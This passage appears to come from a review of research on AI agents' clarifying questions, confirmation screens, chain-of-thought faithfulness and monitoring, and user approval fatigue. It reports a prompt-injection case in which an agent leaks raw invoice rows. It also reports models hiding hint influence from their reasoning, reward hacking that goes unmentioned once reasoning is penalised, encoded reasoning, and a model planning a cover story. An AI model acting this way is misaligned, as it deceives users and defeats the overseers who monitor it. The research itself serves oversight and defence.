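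Dong and colleagues tested the procedure on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and shopping requests with details removed. It needed no tuning and matched or beat the best alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned those alternatives for each condition. In a game that mixed animals and diseases, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model and a penalty of 0.05 per question, it scored 5.01, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative.

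The method did worse when the penalty for asking was high. With a penalty of 0.20 per question, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored zero. The calculation depends on the model's own probability estimates, which were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases. Dong and colleagues also supplied the possible actions and questions in advance. In an open-ended task, the agent first has to notice that it lacks information, which may be the hardest part.

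### Whether agents notice what they don't know

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 300 programming and database tasks, after removing or obscuring three to five necessary facts in each. One request was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". The agent could get each fact from a simulated person, but only by asking about it specifically.

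The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded, first when the agent had all the facts and then when it had to ask for the missing ones. Recall is the share of missing facts the agent asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that were relevant.

| Model | Tasks | All facts given (%) | Has to ask (%) | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Databases | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 |
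| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Databases | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Databases | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programming | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Programming | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Programming | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 |

Success rates were low partly because an agent that found three of four missing facts still failed. Recall is the fairer measure, and it was below 40% for every model on programming. Newer models have since replaced these, but the results match the earlier finding that agents tend to invent missing details. GPT-5.4 asked too few questions, while on databases Gemini asked many that were too broad to get an answer.

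Trinh and colleagues score agents by the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), which stops an agent from doing well by asking about everything. An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five missing facts has 80% recall but 8% precision, so it scores only 14.5%.

Agents are better at deciding when to ask if something visibly blocks them. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, put obstacles into programming tasks that only outside help could remove. Agents nearly always found enough evidence that they needed help, but in 34.0% of runs they kept trying until they ran out of budget. Giving them a tool for calling for help cut that share to 6.7%. An agent that lacks a definition of "quick" isn't blocked in the same way, because it can pick a number and continue.

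The timing of a question also matters. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) left information out of 84 tasks and supplied it at different points in the run. In one set of tasks, agents that lacked part of the goal had a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Supplying the missing part 10% of the way through the run raised this to 78%, about as good as having it from the start. Supplying it at 30% raised the chance to 50%, and by 70% it no longer helped.

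Missing inputs, such as which data source to use, were less urgent. Gulati and colleagues conclude that supplying them remains useful until about halfway through a run, though by then it raised the success rate only from 33% to 36%.

An agent often can't ask everything at the start. In the database tasks by Trinh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the missing facts when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. It makes sense to ask about the goal first, then explore without changing anything, and ask the remaining questions before making changes. Current agents often don't do this. Of the three models that Gulati and colleagues studied, Gemini 3 Flash never asked, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average not until 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average not until halfway through.

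Telling a model to ask when it is unsure doesn't seem to be enough, but models do appear to learn when to ask through training. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked vague questions that didn't recover the missing information. They trained a model with two rewards. One depended on whether the request was really ambiguous, and the other on how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer. The trained model beat competing models on three sets of questions, although the best of them was larger. Trinh and colleagues also improved a model's questions by training it, and the gains carried over between programming and databases.

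### When to check a long task

The methods so far apply to one decision at a time. In a long task, a mistake also spoils the work that follows it, so a question can be worth asking just to catch the mistake sooner. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to schedule such questions.

They first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks each. The participants usually checked whether the result looked right and, if it didn't, went back through the steps to diagnose the first error. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

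The model puts a time on each part of this pattern. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i and will next check after step j. Let s_k be the chance that the agent gets step k right, and let T*(i) be the expected user time from step i to the end with the best choice of later checks. The expected time with the next check at j is

T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × T*(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose steps i + 1 to m + correct + redo steps m to j + T*(m − 1)],

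where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. The chance of no error is s_{i+1} × … × s_j, and the chance that the first error is at step m is s_{i+1} × … × s_{m−1} × (1 − s_m).

The algorithm finds the best schedule by working backward from the last step to the first. With one step left, there is only one place to check. With two steps left, it compares checking after the next step with checking after both, using the answer it already has for the last step. A 16-step task has 32,768 possible schedules, but the algorithm only has to evaluate 136 pairs of a starting point and a next check, so the calculation is quick. Zhou and colleagues leave out the time the user spends on corrections, because the user has to correct every error no matter when it is found.

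Here is the calculation with two steps left, an 85% chance of getting each right, and every cost set to 1. For the last step alone,

T*(1) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + T*(1)) = 1.53.

The unknown is on both sides because the agent can fail again when it redoes the step. If the user checks only at the end, the expected time T satisfies

T = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 2 + T) + 0.85 × 0.15 × (2 + 1 + 1.53),

which gives 2.39. The second term covers an error in the first step, which the user finds after looking at one step but which makes the agent redo both. The third covers an error in the second step. If the user checks after each step instead,

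T = 1 + 0.85 × 1.53 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + T),

which gives 3.06. Less reliable agents reverse the order:

| Chance of getting each step right | One check at the end | A check after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2.39 | 3.06 |
| 0.62 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 8.0 |

An extra check always takes time, but it saves time only if the agent has already made a mistake. In a two-step task, the agent has to make mistakes quite often for extra checks to save more time than they take. In a longer task, an early mistake can spoil more later work, so extra checks can be worthwhile even with a more reliable agent.

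Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedules on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, with success rates of 87.5% to 93% per step. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's schedule and once with a single check at the end. The model's schedule cut the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds (13.54%), and 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred it.

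The time saved depended on where the error was. The schedule cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. People also spent 38% less time on each check, probably because they had fewer steps to review.

The 13.54% is an average over runs that all contained an error. Participants also did one error-free run, but only so that they wouldn't expect a mistake every time. In a run without errors, extra checks can only add time. The success rates in the study imply that agents would finish a whole task correctly about a third of the time. Three of the four models tested by Zhang and colleagues completed about 95% of their tasks, although the tasks were different. With agents that reliable, the scheduling model would schedule far fewer checks.

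The model also makes several assumptions:

- A result is clearly right or wrong.
- The user reviews the steps in order, starting from the last confirmed one.
- Once a step is wrong, everything after it is wrong too.
- A check that looks right means that all earlier steps were right.

The first and last of these sometimes failed even in the initial observations. In 5 of 40 runs, people missed an error. In two of those runs, the agent had picked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport, a choice users might disagree about. The most common error was also easy to miss, because the action in the agent's log didn't match the one in the screenshot. For example, the log gave the date as 4 July when the screen showed 9 July.

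The model counts only the time needed to redo a step. This is a more serious limit for an agent that can spend money, because redoing a non-refundable booking doesn't recover the money. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money and risk to the cost of redoing a step, and requiring some checks however accurate the agent is, but they leave both for later work. Until then, a developer could use the paper's schedule for reversible steps and always apply the expected-cost rule before an irreversible one.

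### When approved steps add up to a forbidden outcome

Checking actions separately can also miss the risk they carry together. Suppose an agent makes ten payments of £20, each with a 2% chance of being unwanted, and the user would catch 90% of mistakes if asked. Asking about each payment is worth 36p, less than the 50p the question costs, so the agent spends £200 without asking. A limit on total spending solves this case, but some other combinations of actions are harder to detect.

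*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to compare supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". A prompt injection in one supplier's note causes the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name looks ordinary. Only someone who knows how the agent made the file can tell that sending it breaks the user's instruction.

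They call this a cumulative authorisation failure. A better description of the final action wouldn't prevent it, because the problem is how that action relates to an earlier step and the original request. A complete log would give the user the evidence but leave them to piece it together.

Their remedy, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, does that work in software. A recorder outside the model notes each tool call and what it did, without using the agent's own account. For every new file, it keeps a list of the sources behind it:

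sources of the new file ⊇ sources of file 1 ∪ … ∪ sources of file k,

where files 1 to k are those the agent read to make it. Sensitive material therefore stays on the list even if the agent copies it several times under different names. A correct file of totals also comes from the raw rows, so the software has to consider what the agent did with them as well.

Before the agent sends anything, the user sees their original restriction word for word, the exact file and recipient, and a statement of the combined effect, which in the example is that an attachment built from raw invoice rows would go to the auditor. The user can open the records that support this statement. If the software lacks the evidence to judge an action, it reports this instead of treating the action as safe.

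Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions.

| Screen | Forbidden actions approved (%) | Permitted actions approved (%) | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0 | 91.7 | 16.3 |
| Exact tool call | 43.3 | 90.0 | 23.4 |
| Call, original instruction and full log | 32.5 | 87.5 | 38.6 |
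| Ledger | 24.2 | 85.8 | 33.2 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The ledger contains the same facts as the full log, and it is uncertain whether people did better with the ledger. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points in the ledger's favour, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 forbidden actions with either screen. A single sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

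We can apply the expected-cost rule to these results. For a £150 loss and a 2% chance that the action is unwanted, a question with the short description is worth £1.35, because people caught 45% of the forbidden actions. A question with the ledger is worth about £2.28. The ledger takes about twice as long to read, so if reading the short description costs the user 50p, reading the ledger costs about £1.02. After subtracting these costs, the ledger is still worth more, at £1.26 compared with 85p. If the possible loss is only £50, neither question is worth its cost, so a detailed screen makes sense mainly for actions that could cause serious losses.

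The real benefit is probably smaller. Half of the requests in the experiment were bad, and people who rarely see a bad request may stop reading closely. The calculation also leaves out cases where people wrongly rejected a permitted action, which were somewhat more common with the ledger.

Software can also use these records to block an action without asking the user. Hossain and colleagues had the software block any action that it judged to be a violation or couldn't judge. In 120 runs with an attack, an agent built on a small Llama model carried out 52 forbidden actions without the block and 6 with it. In 120 harmless runs, the block reduced the number of completed tasks only from 104 to 100. But the records must be nearly complete for this to work well. When some were missing, the agent completed only 76.7% of the harmless tasks, because the software blocked too many actions that it couldn't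 judge. Hossain and colleagues suggest referring those uncertain cases to the user and explaining what evidence is missing.

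## Whether the agent's stated reasoning shows the user what it is doing

The Cumulative Consent Ledger builds its warnings without relying on the agent's account of its actions. Without such a ledger, a user may have little except the agent's explanation to go on when approving an action. Suppose the hotel agent wants to hold the room without breakfast "because it is the only one within your limit". This is true, but if the search results also labelled the room "Recommended", the agent might have chosen it for that reason instead, and the user would have no way of knowing.

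An agent's stated reasoning is faithful to the extent that it reflects what determined the model's output. This is different from being correct. An agent that writes "I'm choosing this room because the website recommends it" may be accurately reporting why it chose the room, even though that is a bad reason.

### Planting a hint to test faithfulness

Nobody can simply look up the real reason for a model's answer, so researchers supply one. They ask a question twice, and the second time they add a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model answers B without the hint and C with it, the hint probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning:

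disclosure rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all switched answers.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that models could rely on a cue in the prompt and leave it out of their explanations. Researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models in 2025. According to *Mind the GAP* (2026), a paper on the safety of tool calls, those models mentioned the cues in fewer than 20% of the cases where they used them.

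The test can understate or overstate how often models disclose a hint's influence. A model's answer can change by chance, in which case there was no influence to disclose. A model can also mention the professor once and then argue for C as if it had worked out the answer independently. The test counts this as disclosure, although the reader doesn't learn how the hint affected the answer.

### When the hint comes from a tool

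An agent gets most of its information from tools rather than the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the source makes a difference. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of the user's own leanings. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. It either stated the user's preference outright or was raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer it.

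The researchers counted a preference as disclosed only if the model wrote in its reasoning that it would tailor the answer to it. If F is the share of answers that follow the preference and D is the share of those with a disclosure, then

share that follow it silently = F × (1 − D).

For example, if half the answers follow the preference and 40% of those disclose it, 30% of all answers follow it silently.

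In the experiment, answers followed the preference 43% to 58% of the time. Every model was less likely to disclose that it had followed the preference when the text came from a tool than when the identical text was in the user's message. Depending on the model, following the preference without disclosing it was 3 to 21 percentage points more common with tool results. Models also disclosed less when they had to infer the preference. Gema and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the models to treat tool results differently, or just to report them differently.

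Asking the models to be more open didn't reliably help. Telling them to name the source of every relevant fact and explain how it shaped the answer narrowed the gap on seven models and widened it on four. In four of the seven models where the gap narrowed, it did so mostly because they became less open about the user's messages. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

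Gema and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, look for answers that followed a preference. They measured how often it rated a random answer that followed a preference above a random one that didn't, so guessing would score 50%. With the reasoning included, it scored 71% to 73%. The reasoning added only 1 to 2 points when the preference was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the preference was in a tool result. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained 2 to 3 points from the reasoning in every condition.

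The hotel agent also reads reviews, labels and prices through tools, so if its explanation doesn't mention a review, the user can't conclude that the review had no influence. The study differs from this case because the researchers wrote the tool calls instead of letting the models choose them, and the behavior they studied, adapting an answer to someone's politics, is not a dangerous action.

### Whether the decision comes before the reasoning

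An explanation could also leave out the real reason for an action because the model chose the action before writing the explanation. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for such early decisions in two small reasoning models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal numbers as input, to predict whether the model would call a tool. Before the model had written a word, the probe scored above 90% in all four tests, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. This early prediction matched the probe's prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

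The researchers then tried to change the model's decision about whether to call a tool. They took the average internal state before a tool call, subtracted the average state before a decision not to call one, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's internal state while it ran. The strongest setting reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test. Adding an unrelated direction reversed none.

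In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available set the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music. When the researchers pushed it towards a tool call, it again wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't play music, but concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100. Someone reading that reasoning would find an argument for the action but not its cause, which was the researchers' intervention.

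The reasoning may still affect the decision. Many of these decisions are easy, so it isn't surprising that a probe can predict them early, and the reasoning may have changed the rest. The researchers also kept steering the model while it wrote, so the steering may have changed the decision by changing the reasoning.

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents carry out the decisions they state, but that those decisions do not always follow from the reasoning before them. A statement such as "I will book the room without breakfast" is therefore a better guide to what the agent will do than the reasoning that leads up to it. The measured mismatch between stated and actual decisions varied about tenfold with the method used to extract the stated decision from the text, so a harness should have the model state its decision in a separate field.

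Even when an agent's reasoning includes a warning, the agent may not act on it. *Mind the GAP* separately measures cases where a model writes about a risk and then makes the forbidden tool call.

### What happened when Google penalised the reasoning

One tempting remedy is to train models not to write about bad behaviour. Google did this by accident, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, describes the result. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that does nothing except pass the tests. The practice is also known as reward hacking. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reproduces the main figures:

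| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Shortcut-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

So the model discussed shortcuts much less but did not take fewer. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the features associated with them did, every 100 shortcuts at the start would have grown to 126 by the end, and the number taken without discussion would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46.

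The mechanism is the same reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models, which makes attempts with above-average scores more likely. Suppose a solution that passes the tests earns 1 point, and the grader subtracts 0.5 if it reads about a shortcut. (These numbers are invented.)

| Kind of attempt | Average score |
|---|---|
| Honest attempt that passes 40% of the time | 0.4 |
| Shortcut that the model mentions | 0.5 |
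| Shortcut that the model doesn't mention | 1.0 |

Only the silent shortcut scores above the average of the three, so training makes it more common. The model can learn to leave out the incriminating sentence without planning to conceal anything, because attempts that happen to omit it score higher.

After Google removed the grader's access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Two small runs are weak evidence, but other experiments have had similar results. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes one in which penalising bad reasoning led models to take shortcuts while writing harmless-looking reasoning, and another in which penalising particular strings led models to encode their reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use Google's accident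 to explain why the company doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Training an agent on users' ratings of its reasoning could create the same problem. Users would probably give low ratings to reasoning that mentions a shortcut, and the agent could get better ratings just by not mentioning it.

### Why reasoning is more informative on hard tasks

The argument for reading the reasoning anyway is that, as described earlier, a transformer can do only so many steps in a row before it has to write something down. On a long enough task, the model needs the text to finish the calculation, so at least part of the calculation is there to read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper with about 40 authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, calls this a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety. In a talk on the paper,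 *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (2025), Korbak added that models struggle to keep information out of their reasoning even when told to.

In a small example, Mouseli and Moayedi gave file-archiving agents pairs of histories in which a file's lock had switched once, leaving the file locked in one history and unlocked in the other. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B mostly acted on the old state. It moved the file in 17 cases where it was now locked and in 4 where it was now unlocked. With its own reasoning, it moved the file in 4 locked cases and 37 unlocked ones. The model worked out the current state in its written steps, so a reader could have checked them.

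This is compatible with the hint experiments. Following a hint takes no calculation, so the model can do it without writing anything about it. A forty-step plan to get around a company's security would be much harder to carry out without writing about it. The reasoning is therefore most useful for catching complicated misbehaviour and least useful for checking simple choices, such as picking one hotel room over another. Many of the actions users approve are simple choices like this.

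*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* warns that a monitor can see an incorrect derivation even when the model needed that reasoning to reach its answer.

Many researchers now treat monitorability, meaning whether a reader can detect a particular behaviour from the reasoning, as a separate question from faithfulness. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, found that one doesn't guarantee the other. In a test on security flaws in code, they found evidence inside the models that the relevant information was present and influenced the output, but a monitor did no better than always guessing the more common label, even with the reference answer. In a test with hints from an authority, a monitor could tell which answers had changed, but the researchers couldn't isolate a compact mechanism behind the change using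 seven kinds of internal analysis.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists three ways monitoring can fail: the reasoning may omit relevant information, it may be too hard to understand, or the monitor may draw the wrong conclusion from clear reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports a case that falls somewhere between the first and the third. One model wrote in its reasoning that it was hiding information from the user and planned a cover story, which an attentive reader would catch. Another described its omission as offering "a different perspective", which sounds harmless.

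*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites evaluations from 2026 in which most leading models were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training can improve monitorability, though it is uncertain whether the improvement would survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion.

New model designs could weaken the argument from hard tasks. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's Astra used recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model do more computation before it writes the next token, so it leaves less of its reasoning written out. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, didn't deny this but put Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra still has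 to write out much of its work on long problems. But each increase in depth lets a model solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning.

### Why users often see only a summary

In most of these experiments, the researchers could read the model's full reasoning, but users of commercial products often can't. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI provides only summaries of its reasoning models' chains of thought, and presents this as a safety measure. Google displays the full text in one of its consoles, but developers who use the model through their own software get only an encrypted signature. *Beyond Training* also lists a setting in which Anthropic returns the raw text, but Anthropic's documentation describes at most a summary written by a different model.

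Keeping raw reasoning private helps safety in one way, because the company has less reason to train the reasoning to look good. But the user then depends on a second model to pick out the important parts of the reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that Claude's hidden reasoning was about five times as long as the displayed summary, and that summaries sometimes misstated it, for example by presenting a tentative recollection as a definite value.

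An error of that kind could matter a great deal when the agent asks the user for confirmation. Suppose the hotel agent's original reasoning is faithful and describes the room as "probably refundable, though the terms don't say", but the user sees only a summary that shortens this to "the room is refundable". The summary omits the uncertainty that would have prompted the user to check.

### When the described action isn't the one that runs

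Even a perfectly faithful explanation covers only what the model meant to do. In one case observed by Zhou and colleagues, an agent planning a trip listed "click July 4th" while the screen showed 9 July. The agent may well have been trying to select the 4th and clicked the wrong part of the calendar.

Such a mismatch is easy to miss because participants often skimmed the list of actions for an overview before looking at individual steps, and the list looked fine. Some of the products that Zhou and colleagues reviewed link each listed step to a screenshot, which at least lets the user compare the two. Others show only a screen recording, with no list to compare it with.

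The risk that an agent misdescribes its action depends on whether it makes structured calls or clicks on a screen. In a structured call such as `change_booking(night="Friday")`, the harness can show the user the same arguments it will send. A click specifies only a position on the screen, so its effect depends on what the page displays at that moment. If the agent describes a click as "Select Friday", that is the model's interpretation, and the harness has to read the selected date from the page to check it.

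### What a confirmation screen should show

A confirmation screen should therefore get its facts from sources other than the model wherever it can. For the hotel booking, it could show:

| Information | Source |
|---|---|
| Station Hotel, Friday night, £24 to pay now | The saved tool call and the hotel's current price |
| £144 in total, against a limit of £150 for everything | The harness's own sum and the user's reply, word for word |
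| Breakfast no longer included | A comparison of the old booking with the new one |
| No refund after payment | The hotel's terms, with a link to them |
| Why the agent chose this room | The agent, labelled as its own explanation |

The agent's explanation comes last because it is the least reliable item. It is still worth including because it can reveal a misunderstanding that the booking details wouldn't, such as "the £150 limit covers only the new charge". It can also contradict the facts above it, which is a good reason to stop. The screen should never present it as evidence that the action is safe. Some automated reviewers don't receive the agent's reasoning.

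If the explanation relies on a fact from a tool result, the screen should link to that result. The user can then check whether "the hotel recommends this room" came from the hotel or from a guest review. If the harness can't retrieve a detail, such as the refund terms, the screen should mark it as unknown instead of showing the model's guess.

For an agent that works by clicking, the harness should read the date, room and price from the page just before the final click and show them to the user.

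## How well people check what they approve

A confirmation screen that shows all the right facts can still fail, because the user may approve the action without reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code originally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. This kept users safe, but after enough routine requests they stopped paying close attention to what they were approving, a problem known as approval fatigue.

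### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* in August 2026, just before it replaced permission prompts with automated review for many users. It reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Users start 25% of interactive sessions with the prompts switched off. About half of command-line users have written rules that let some commands run automatically. Many of these rules cover any command that starts with `python`, which in practice allows any program to run.

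People find the prompts tiresome, but a high approval rate doesn't prove that they approve without reading, because most requests are harmless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by agents built on Claude appeared to be irreversible. A careful user who gets 1,000 requests, 30 of them bad, and refuses exactly those 30 has an approval rate of 97%. A careless user who gets 1,000 requests, 10 of them bad, and refuses one bad request and 29 harmless ones has the same rate.

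The figure for plans is just as hard to interpret, because a plan contains many choices the user might want to change, and rejecting it is the normal way to ask for changes. A request to run a project's tests leaves little to disagree with. We can't measure how well people check requests without knowing which ones were bad.

### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 professional testers, whom it paid through a research company. They did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew it was an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no harm. The research company recorded each tester's decision.

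Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Early in a session about 17% did, but after 50 or more earlier prompts only about 5% did. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
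| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added very little protection if they had checked commands after the reviewer. They refused six of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed, so the same decisions would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers had less reason to be careful than someone working on a real project. The code wasn't theirs, they had nothing to lose, and they may not have known which files mattered. But people may try harder when they know someone is evaluating them, and the test commands were clearly dangerous, while many real ones are ambiguous. These effects have opposite influences on the result, so 13.6% is a poor estimate for any particular user. For the testers themselves, the margin of error due to chance is only about two percentage points either way.

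The comparison with the reviewer needs more caution, because Anthropic commissioned the test and sells the reviewer. There is also no figure for how many harmless commands the reviewer would have blocked in the same sessions, and a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The decline over a session may partly reflect which testers remained, since those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

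Still, none of this is likely to bring the 13.6% figure close to reliable checking. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe, but adds that the reviewer would also have let 11% of the commands run.

### What users say about their own checking

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 people who use coding agents how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. The share who answered "often" or "very often" ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for going online or using connected tools, and 64% gave one of those answers for at least one type.

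| Group | Often approve at least one type without close review (%) |
|---|---|
| Carefully review most or all of the agent's code | 61 |
| Review less of it | 67 |
| Know of a security or privacy problem involving agents | 70 |
| Know of none | 43 |

The difference between the first two groups could easily be due to chance. Someone can read every line of code an agent writes and still approve a command that deletes data, because the deletion may leave no trace in the code.

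The other comparison is more surprising because the people who knew about problems were less careful. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have led them both to hear about more incidents and to approve more actions. The survey can't show what causes the difference, but it doesn't support the idea that telling developers about the risks is enough to make them careful.

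Approving something without close review can make sense, as with a familiar command that can't do much damage, and Wu and colleagues are careful to call it a habit instead of an error. They also had to rely on what people said about themselves.

People may well overestimate how carefully they check what they approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 47.7% of 107 software practitioners said they read permission requests carefully. Yet only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers noticed a clearly dangerous command, although the two groups and settings were different. About a third of the practitioners (33.6%) admitted that they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that checking defeats the purpose of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

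Salerno and colleagues conclude that if a user has approved the same kind of action fifty times, this may reflect fatigue or a deadline more than a wish to allow it. If so, those approvals are a bad reason for a harness that learns from past decisions to stop asking for confirmation.

Their interviews also show that catching a bad request may not be enough. One participant refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking but carried on with the task. The participant couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals.

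### Why attention declines

Researchers studied two parts of this problem long before LLM agents existed. The first is complacency. When a machine nearly always works, people monitor it less and get less practice at stepping in when it fails. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. Wu and colleagues note that later work found people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks. People usually delegate to an agent so that they can do other tasks.

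The second is habituation, in which people respond less to a signal each time it recurs, as they do with browser warnings and cookie notices. An approval prompt tends to cause both problems, because it looks much the same every time and the agent is usually right.

Skipping the text can also be a reasonable way to save time. At the median speed for the shortest description in Hossain and colleagues' approval-screen experiment, a user would spend about 27 minutes a day on 100 prompts, nearly all of it on harmless actions.

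*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar change over several months in 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project) from coding agents. The table compares the first and second halves of each person's reviews, except for comments, where it compares the first and last tenths.

| Measure | Earlier reviews | Later reviews |
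|---|---|---|
| Approved | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Habituation probably explains part of the rise in approval of agents' code. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, and the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. The proposed changes didn't get smaller, and approval of changes written by people fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code, so they can't rule out that it improved, which would make approving more of it sensible.

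A visible failure often makes people pay attention again. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily found mistakes that made the automatic checks fail, but they often missed mistakes the checks didn't catch, and were still highly confident. Many did look at the code, but their review was too general to reveal the problem.

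A dangerous command is more like the second case. Nothing has failed when the prompt appears, so the user gets no cue that this request is different from the last forty.

### Whether fewer questions help

Asking less often, an obvious remedy for approval fatigue, might help only a little. Even early in a session, five out of six of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command. Unless they brought a habit of approving from their everyday work, removing every earlier prompt would have raised the share of refusals only from 13.6% to about 17%.

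In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

One group decided on every action. For the second group, a model let eight harmless actions run and left the other ten, including all seven that went too far, for the participants to decide. The third group first set standing rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

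| | Every action | Model filter | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
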